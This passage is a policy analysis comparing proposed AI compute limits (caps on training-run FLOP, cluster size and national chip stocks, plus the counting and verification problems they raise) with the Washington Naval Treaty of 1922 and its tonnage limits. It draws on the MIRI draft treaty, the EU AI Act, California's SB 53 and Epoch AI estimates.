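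A per-run cap resembles the limit on a single ship because larger runs generally produce more capable models. But a navy that built a 35,000-ton battleship had used up that tonnage for twenty years, while a developer who finishes a run can start another on the same chips the next day. Dividing a fleet's total tonnage by the maximum size of a ship gave a fixed number of ships, whereas dividing total computing capacity by the per-run cap gives a number of runs per year. One million H100-equivalents working at half their full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for fifteen runs of 10^27 FLOP or more than 1,500 runs of 10^25.

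A cluster is more like a shipyard than a ship, because it produces models as a shipyard produced ships. The naval treaties never limited the length of a slipway or a dry dock, so their limit on ship size is not a close precedent for a cluster cap, even though a large data centre is a single expensive object that satellites can see. Unlike a shipyard, which could not build a battleship on a slipway made for destroyers however long it took, a small cluster can in principle complete a very large training run if it has enough time. A cluster cap therefore limits how fast a developer can train a model, but not the size of the training run.

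### The published proposals

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

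A second group, mostly independent researchers, proposes a "Compute Pause Button". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines limits built into chips with tracking of chip sales, export controls and production quotas.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that included numbers. Two are discussed above, and the others are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The table's figures for Miotti and Aguirre come from that comparison. The H100 counts are conversions at 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed Scher and colleagues use in their definition.

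| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run needs approval or a licence above | Cluster banned above | Cluster needs monitoring or a licence above | Limit on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No ban by size | 16 H100s | Optional yearly limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | None listed |
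| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | None listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No figure | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example | No figure | National quotas |

The last row is less definite than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a ban and give no cluster figure, although Koopmanschap also worked on the original paper. That paper gives 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second as examples of figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes them as triggers for "higher scrutiny". It does aim to prevent training runs above some critical level, so it is fair to say that it proposes a ban, but not that it sets the ban at 10^25 FLOP.

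The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the amount of computation already used to train existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 2.7 × 10^25. Such gains are similar to getting more fighting power from each ton of warship, and they are why the draft restricts research into better training methods as well as the size of runs.

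Miotti's and Aguirre's bans allow far larger training runs. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes 10^26 FLOP as twice what Meta used to train its Llama 405B model, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would use twenty times as much compute as Meta did.

Some models already exceed the limit, and nobody can recall every copy because many developers have published their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but would ban further training of any one of them with more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. The Washington treaty similarly let navies keep old battleships but restricted what they could add to them.

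The two proposals to limit chip production have different purposes. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could jointly set a yearly maximum that allowed countries to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The limit would stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues want quotas to slow AI development generally and give regulators time to test models. Governments would divide a quota among their manufacturers, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs, and adjust it as risks and demand changed.

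Some recent proposals would regulate how companies use their computing power instead of limiting the number of chips or the size of a training run. After more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to pace AI development, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested rules for how American companies divide their computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of it on running models for outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results it published, leaving 5 percent for everything else.

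For a company with one million H100-equivalents, 5 percent is 50,000. At half their peak speed, those chips would take 47 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen months to complete one of 10^27. If the company doubled its chips, both times would halve. A limit on the share of chips therefore slows training without capping the size of a run, and it loosens as the company adds chips. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure what the models can do and adjust the percentages as needed.

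### How a cluster cap limits the length of a run

A training run's minimum length is its total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. Under Aguirre's limits, a run of 10^27 FLOP on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP per second would take at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real clusters spend much of their time waiting for data or recovering from faults. At half speed, the run would take about 231 days. A developer using a legal cluster to break the ban would have to keep it busy for months, which would give inspectors time to notice.

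Miotti's cluster limit is ten times lower than Aguirre's, so a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 10^8 seconds, or more than three years. Few developers would start a run that long, because better chips and methods would overtake it before it finished. If a year is the longest practical run, a cluster at Miotti's limit could reach only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the ban at 10^27 would rarely matter. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so the ban would be the tighter limit. The licensing thresholds in both proposals have the same ratios of run size to cluster speed, so the largest unlicensed cluster would need more than three years to reach a licensable run under Miotti's figures and 116 days under Aguirre's.

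With the example figures from Al Ramiah and colleagues, the largest cluster allowed could reach the training-run cap of 10^25 FLOP in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. The cluster cap would therefore barely help enforce the cap on runs.

Scher and colleagues chose their 16-chip threshold based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach their limits on training runs. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and work at half capacity. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that someone with a small undeclared cluster could train a model that should have had approval. Training a prohibited model on it would be very difficult, so the cluster rule helps enforce the cap on training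 runs.

It gives less support to the limit on further training of existing models. At the same speed, sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A group with a powerful published model and half a million dollars of hardware could pass that limit in one summer while owning too few chips to have to declare them.

The support also depends on preventing small clusters from combining. If ten groups of sixteen chips could train one model together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks instead of two years. The draft treaty therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or, most importantly, work together on the same job. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data flow between them and got comparable performance.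 They conclude that limits on linking chips may help for a while but will lose much of their value, and that governments should use them only alongside limits on total computation.

A cap on computation has a similar loophole if it applies to each device, because a developer can divide a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Regulators would have to trace which computations went into the finished model and add them up.

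### National totals

None of the four proposals sets a national limit on chips like the Washington treaty's limit of 525,000 tons of capital ships for the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in the eight proposals they studied into categories that include production caps, export controls and registers of chip locations, but none of the categories is a limit on national holdings.

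The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains most of what a cap on a country's stock of AI chips would need. Each country would report the location, type and number of the AI chips in its declared clusters every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any. A cap would require much the same register, plus a maximum. The treaty's rules on training, chip sites and production set no such maximum because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because access to chips gives countries a reason to join.

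They acknowledge that a country abandoning the agreement would still have its chips and might be able to attempt superintelligence quickly. If governments had instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest limiting how many chips a particular buyer may purchase, with different treatment for different countries. They give no numbers for these limits. They would apply them through export controls, which do not restrict a country that buys chips from its own factories.

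*AI 2040: Plan A*, by AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, which lets governments see what companies are doing and enforce safeguards. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan's outline of the deal doesn't set a number of chips for each country. It relies on openness and on "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

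The plan does include a possible cap on the total amount of consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the worry is a secret project that gathers 5 to 10 percent as much hardware as all the consumer devices of 2026 contain. No government could do that unnoticed today, but it might become possible if rapid economic growth greatly increased production. If output of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, the plan suggests that governments might need a cap-and-trade system, in which they fix a total and let people buy and sell shares of it, or might redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Such a cap would be conditional, and it would cover the chips that matter least to AI today.

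The United States once wrote a cap on other countries' AI chips into its regulations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. SemiAnalysis lists the United States and 18 allies in the top tier, and 23 countries under arms embargoes, plus Macau, in the bottom one. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import AI hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The rule also restricted developers outside the top tier that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it combined a limit on each country's total imports with a threshold for single training runs.

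The national total did not cover every chip in a middle-tier country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that approved cloud companies from top-tier countries could install chips in a middle-tier country without using up its allowance. Each company had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with one million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed 70,000 in a single middle-tier country, more than that country's limit.

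In any agreement that sets national limits on chip stocks, governments would have to decide which country each chip counts against. A warship belonged to one navy wherever it sailed, but an American company can own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in Brazil, so the chips could be counted against any of the three countries.

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. Unlike the treaty Hughes negotiated, the rule imposed limits on other countries but set no total for the United States, much as the victors of 1919 had limited Germany's navy but not their own.

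### Appeals to the 1922 treaty

Two of these publications and commentaries on AI agreements mention the Washington treaty directly, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

Scher and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent twice. They expect the objection that their limit on training runs is below the size of runs developers already do, and reply that the treaty's displacement limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, which the treaty listed by name. They also compare their register of chips with the treaty's lists of ships and its rule that each power tell the others when it replaced a ship. In their view, a precedent shows that governments can carry out such a measure but not that it will work.

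The comparison with scrapping fits the draft treaty poorly. Navies scrapped ships mainly to bring their fleets down towards the agreed totals, and the draft sets no such total. Its limit on a single training run corresponds to the naval limit on a single ship, which did not cause any completed battleship to be scrapped. Britain kept even *Hood*, which exceeded it. The scrapping lists would be a better precedent for a treaty that required countries to give up chips. The comparison with ship inventories is sounder, because both agreements depend on each party declaring what it has.

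They also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which is a better precedent for a limit on training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. A country can repeat a nuclear test, just as it can repeat a training run, and the treaty limited the size of each test but not the number of tests.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, treats the naval treaty as a warning. It was published the week before a 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. R Street argues that the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, while its members designed their navies around the limits rather than their strategic needs. Japan then left and built as it liked, after the others had spent years planning for limits that their rival no longer accepted. The commentary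 also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, because the Soviet Union remained a member while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. It recommends that the United States and China talk, agree on voluntary norms and set up crisis channels, but not sign any enforceable agreement.

Part of R Street's account matches the naval record, since Britain had to order guns for its new battleships before it knew whether Japan would accept the same limit. But R Street says Japan began unrestricted construction in 1934, when Japan only gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits bound Japan until the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning.

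R Street's commentary also objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", noting that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) is a poor guide to what the model can do. But the four proposals limit chips and FLOP, which are physical inputs as tonnage was, rather than parameters. Tonnage was also only a rough measure of fighting power, since a navy could double a cruiser's side armour within a few years at nearly the same weight.

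R Street argues more convincingly that a research programme that obeys an agreement can look the same from outside as one that breaks it. Japan could understate a battleship's weight by several thousand tons, but it could not disguise the ship as a freighter. A data centre can train a prohibited model in the same building where it answers customers' questions, and may draw much the same power for both.

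## Counting chips and training computation

Each navy declared the weight of its own ships, and the others had no way to check. Limits on AI would also depend on declared numbers. A chip-stock cap requires counting the chips a country or company holds, adjusted for their speed. The factory, the seller, the owner and the data centre may each have a record of those chips. A per-run cap requires knowing how many arithmetic operations were used to train a model, which often only the developer knows.

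### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The usual conversion divides a chip's top speed on 16-bit numbers by that of an H100. This ignores memory, which limits how large a model a chip can hold. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for three of its chips.

| Chip | Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory |
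|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 0.15 | 1.20 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and reduced its speed to satisfy American export rules. A stock of 100,000 H20s is equivalent to 15,000 H100s by speed and 120,000 by memory. Speed is usually the better guide to how fast chips can pretrain a model, but memory matters more for running a finished model, because the chips then spend much of their time waiting for data. If a cap counted only speed, a country could hold a lot of capacity for running models while using little of its allowance, much as the naval treaties left fuel out of a ship's counted tonnage. Some of that capacity would also help with training, since several newer training methods have models generate large amounts of text.

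Chips also work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, and the gain differs between designs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while older chips are usually twice as fast. A stock of Rubin chips that counts as one million H100-equivalents at 16 bits would therefore count as 2.2 million at 8 bits. Negotiators would have to choose which format to count in, and choosing 16 bits would favour whoever owned the newest chips. Some newer chips also use 4-bit numbers, for which the H100 has no dedicated circuits, so their 4-bit speed has no natural H100 equivalent.

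Counting physical chips would avoid these choices but miss improvements in each chip. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a rival type of AI chip, rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. The average chip therefore rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents in three months. A cap on the number of chips would give manufacturers a strong incentive to make each one more powerful.

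Inspectors would have to rate each new chip design, but that is easier than weighing a foreign warship. Most AI chips are for sale, so an inspector can buy one and measure its speed. A chip that a country designed and kept for its own use would be harder to rate.

### What a training run includes

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, so it mattered little how a rule treated the rest. Developers now use much more computation in later stages.

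One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding less than 10 percent to its training computation. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 also spent longer on each question. A rule that adds up FLOP would hardly distinguish the two models.

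Some researchers would measure the result of pretraining instead of its computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, much as the 1922 limits on battleships left navies free to build cruisers.

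Other computation takes place outside the model's training. A developer can use an existing model to write training text, called synthetic data, for a new one. It can also train a separate reward model to score attempts during reinforcement learning. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent as much computation to train. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could pass on most of its abilities to a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio may not hold for today's much larger models, but a rule that counts only the student's training will leave out most of the computation used to produce the student.

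A definition of training computation must also specify how to count failed attempts. When a run goes wrong, developers often return to a saved copy of the model. The finished model then builds only on the work done before that copy was saved, though the developer may have learned something from the work that was lost. If a rule leaves out abandoned work, developers have a reason to classify large experiments as failures. If it counts all abandoned work, a faulty machine could push a model over the limit.

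Finally, developers often build on earlier models. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. If a rule counted training computation from zero for each version, a developer could use any amount of computation on a model in steps that were each below the limit.

### The rules in Europe and California

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training computation to decide which models need more oversight, but neither prohibits a run for being too large. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess risks and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 took effect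 in January 2026, with a threshold ten times the European one.

| What a rule must settle | EU AI Act and the Commission's guidance | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 floating-point operations | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Later training, including reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | The law does not mention it |
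| Failed attempts | The Act does not mention them | The law does not mention them |
| Changing an earlier model | A company that uses more than a third of the original computation becomes the provider of a new model | Later changes are added to the original run |

The European rule is broader. A recital in the Act's introductory text covers computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives synthetic data as an example. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A regulator might argue that generating synthetic training data was part of the original run, but the law does not settle this. California's law counts operations on whole numbers as well as decimals, while the European Act leaves open whether whole-number operations count.

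The two also differ over who is responsible when one company builds on another's model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company could add almost 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 without becoming the provider of a new one. That is nearly the European threshold for a new model. In California, the law covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If a developer added 2 × 10^25 to another company's model of 9 × 10^25, the result would be over the threshold, but the law would probably not apply to that developer.

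Both laws rely on developers to do the counting. In Europe, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures, without an independent technical check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the California law as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government bodies power to verify what they say. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

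### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model, 10 percent as much for reinforcement learning, and 25 percent as much to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI reports about the same share of synthetic data computation for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of such data. The developer also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on an earlier attempt that it abandoned. The table compares four ways of counting this computation against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

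| Rule | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Pretraining and later training | 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.08 × 10^25 | Above |
| The same, plus the failed attempt | 1.38 × 10^25 | Above |

The European rule counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so this model would be above the threshold. The revoked American executive order of 2023 counted only pretraining and later training, which would have put the total 12 percent below the same threshold. Epoch AI also leaves synthetic data out of its estimates, so anyone relying on them would think the model was exempt in Europe.

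A model ten times as large would raise the same problem in California. Its total would be 8.8 × 10^25 operations without synthetic data, which is below the state's threshold of 10^26, and 1.08 × 10^26 with it, which is above the threshold.

With these percentages, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how synthetic data is treated if its pretraining took between 7.4 and 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or ten times those amounts in California. This range is narrow, but developers choose the size of their runs and could aim for it, as navies designed cruisers to weigh just under 10,000 tons.

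### How many chips outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI identified the facilities that held about three million of them, or 15 percent, but it looked only for large sites.

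Even this count may use the wrong unit. Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but Epoch AI has estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The two figures may be the same estimate, in which case the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents and the number of physical chips is different.

Satellites can find large data centres without their owners' cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. Sites of that size have distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones use the same kinds as hospitals and hotels. The estimate rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but deliberate concealment can make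 even large ones harder to find.

Satellites alone could not enforce a cap on training runs. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in 23 days and California's in about eight months. A site too small for satellites to detect reliably could therefore train a model large enough to come under European oversight.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider following chips from the factory more promising than searching for buildings. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in. The number of sites depends on how small a data centre the agreement covers. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres worldwide at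 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Inspectors would have to watch only a few factories to count new chips. The main ones belong to TSMC and to the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The main gap would be chips sold before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million that have no identified owner, leaving perhaps a million untraced, or about 5 percent of the total.

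### How far outsiders misjudge a run

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation a training run used. When a developer has not published a figure, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, if it knows enough about the model. Otherwise, it can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run.

The number of operations needed to train most language models is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text used in training. For each token, a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula includes only those.

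Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models show how quickly errors in these numbers compound. Nesov first guessed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, based partly on prices and likely profit margins, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic published new information in December 2026, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither change was extreme, but together they cut the total to about a quarter and moved it from above California's threshold to below it.

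Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that its figure included reinforcement learning. If it also included everything else that California counts, most of these models used too little training compute to be frontier models under the state's law.

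Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, in March 2025, when it told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Both corrections came from the developer, and the public had no independent way to check either.

### Checking a run from the inside

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that companies renting out chips can verify how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. A cloud company's bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not whether those chips trained one model or ten. A developer with its own data centre receives no such bill.

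Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari writes that the H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so an agreement signed now would have to work without them for most of its first decade.

Until then, inspectors could audit a data centre's log of jobs and repeat some of the work to check it. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited run. This becomes harder as the site grows. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s 23 days, or about 6 percent of a year, so inspectors would have to account for the other 94 percent of the year's chip-hours to rule it out. A million H100s would need only 0.06 percent of a year, and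 an audit that explained 99 percent of their work would still leave enough chip-hours for fifteen such runs.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that ruling out a large training run appears difficult. Repeating the computation to check it requires a data centre that both sides trust, and other methods of telling one kind of computing job from another may fail if a government is determined to evade them.

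Voluntary access may come sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and announces a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Naval attachés had far less access to foreign shipyards.

### Comparing chips and runs with ships and tonnage

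A cap on the total stock of chips is easier to check than a cap on each training run, because foreign inspectors could count chips more easily than the operations in a run. This broadly matches the naval pattern, in which foreign navies could count ships but not weigh them.

A chip total would be easier to check than a tonnage total in one respect, because inspectors could measure a chip's speed themselves. With ships, a false weight such as *Mogami*'s also made the fleet's total wrong. But chips are much easier to lose track of than ships. A navy had a few hundred warships at most, and no country could have hidden the location of 5 percent of its battleships.

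The size of a training run is probably harder to check than a ship's weight was. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 percent, while Nesov's first figure was about four times the revised one. The comparison is rough, because Nesov was using public information about a company that had no duty to disclose the figure. But a dockyard could work out a warship's weight years after its completion, as reportedly happened with *Gorizia*. Inspectors can't tell from a finished model how much computation went into it, so they would need reliable records from the time of the run.

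## The argument for pairing a chip cap with a run cap

The naval treaties suggest a case for limiting both the AI chips a country holds and the size of each training run. It has four steps:

1. A per-run cap alone would lead developers to train many models right up to the cap.
2. A chip-stock cap alone would lead them to put their chips into a few very large runs.
3. Chips relate to training runs as tonnage related to warships.
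4. An agreement on AI therefore needs both caps.

The first step draws on the treaty cruisers, which all five navies built to the maximum size while nothing limited their total tonnage. The second draws on Britain's offer in 1921 to scrap several old battleships in exchange for two giant ones. The third step is the weakest, and neither episode has much bearing on AI unless that step is true.

### A country with 100,000 chips

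Suppose an agreement allows a country 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 useful FLOP per second, or about half an H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Together they could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

| Per-run cap | Runs the country could complete in a year | Length of each run on all 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | One, of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP | One year |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 30 | 12 days |
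| 10^25 FLOP | About 300 | 28 hours |

If only its chip stock were capped, the country could train one model with thirty times the computation that a 10^26 per-run limit would allow. The per-run limit alone would prevent that, but the country could still double its chips and complete sixty runs a year instead of thirty.

A chip-stock cap could replace the per-run cap only if governments set it very low. To make a run of 10^26 FLOP take at least a year, they would have to limit a country to about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or about 320 for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Chips are also used to run models for users, and 3,200 would not be enough to serve users in a large country. A per-run cap lets a country keep many chips for its users without letting it use them all to train one very large model. This reason for a second cap did not apply to navies, because battleships served no civilian customers.

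### What a developer gains from many runs

A per-run cap gives developers no reason to train the same model repeatedly, because they can copy a finished model as often as they like. Each extra cruiser, by contrast, could escort another convoy.

Thirty different runs are more useful. A developer could try thirty variations on a training method and keep the best. It could train separate models for programming, chemistry and law, and send each question to the right one. If the counting rules allowed, it could also train some models on text written by others. Most of these benefits come from research, so the first step of the argument holds in an altered form. Under a per-run cap, developers would use spare chips to find better methods and to run finished models.

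That research would let the next capped run achieve more, just as naval designers learned to fit more armour into 10,000 tons. It could also use a lot of computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. A per-run cap would restrict only the part of that 64 percent that goes into the largest runs.

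There is little sign so far that developers size their models to stay under legal thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. In the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains this by saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Some of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, whereas a company dodging the threshold would want to get as close to it as possible, as the builders of treaty cruisers did with the tonnage limit.

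Anthropic has also recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company trying to avoid the rules would be unlikely to request this change, although the request also advertises Anthropic's efficiency.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has not kept developers below it either. About 20 models had passed it when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) appeared. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

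This is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a ban. The existing thresholds only bring extra duties, so a developer gains little by avoiding them. Outsiders also know too little about training computation to notice a cluster of models just under a threshold. Even with good figures, they might misread the cluster, since a model kept small to avoid regulation would look the same as one that is small because its developer is efficient. *Defending Compute Thresholds* points out that developers can use techniques that raise a model's capability while saving training computation. Navies did design ships to fit exemptions when the reward was large enough, as Japan did with *Tomozuru*.

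### Whether a chip-stock cap leads to one giant run

A navy gained by putting its tonnage into fewer, larger battleships if a ship's fighting value rose faster than its weight. An AI model's value seems to rise more slowly than the computation used to train it, since each tenfold increase in computation tends to bring a similar improvement. If the value of several models added up like the value of several ships, a developer would do better with many small runs.

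For the hardest tasks, however, the value of several models together is not the sum of their separate values. Ten models that each fail to find a flaw in a well-defended computer network may still fail when they work together, while one better model finds it. If only the best model matters, a developer gains from concentrating its chips on one training run, even though each additional chip improves the model by less.

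Companies without any cap have not gone that far. The example country's 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The leading companies almost certainly have more chips than that, yet most of Anthropic's models for 2026 used less compute than such a run. Companies also need chips for experiments and for paying customers, and a model that took a year to train might be out of date when it was finished. Similarly, when the American navy had a limited total tonnage to divide among carriers, it at first wanted five small ones like *Ranger* instead of two large ones.

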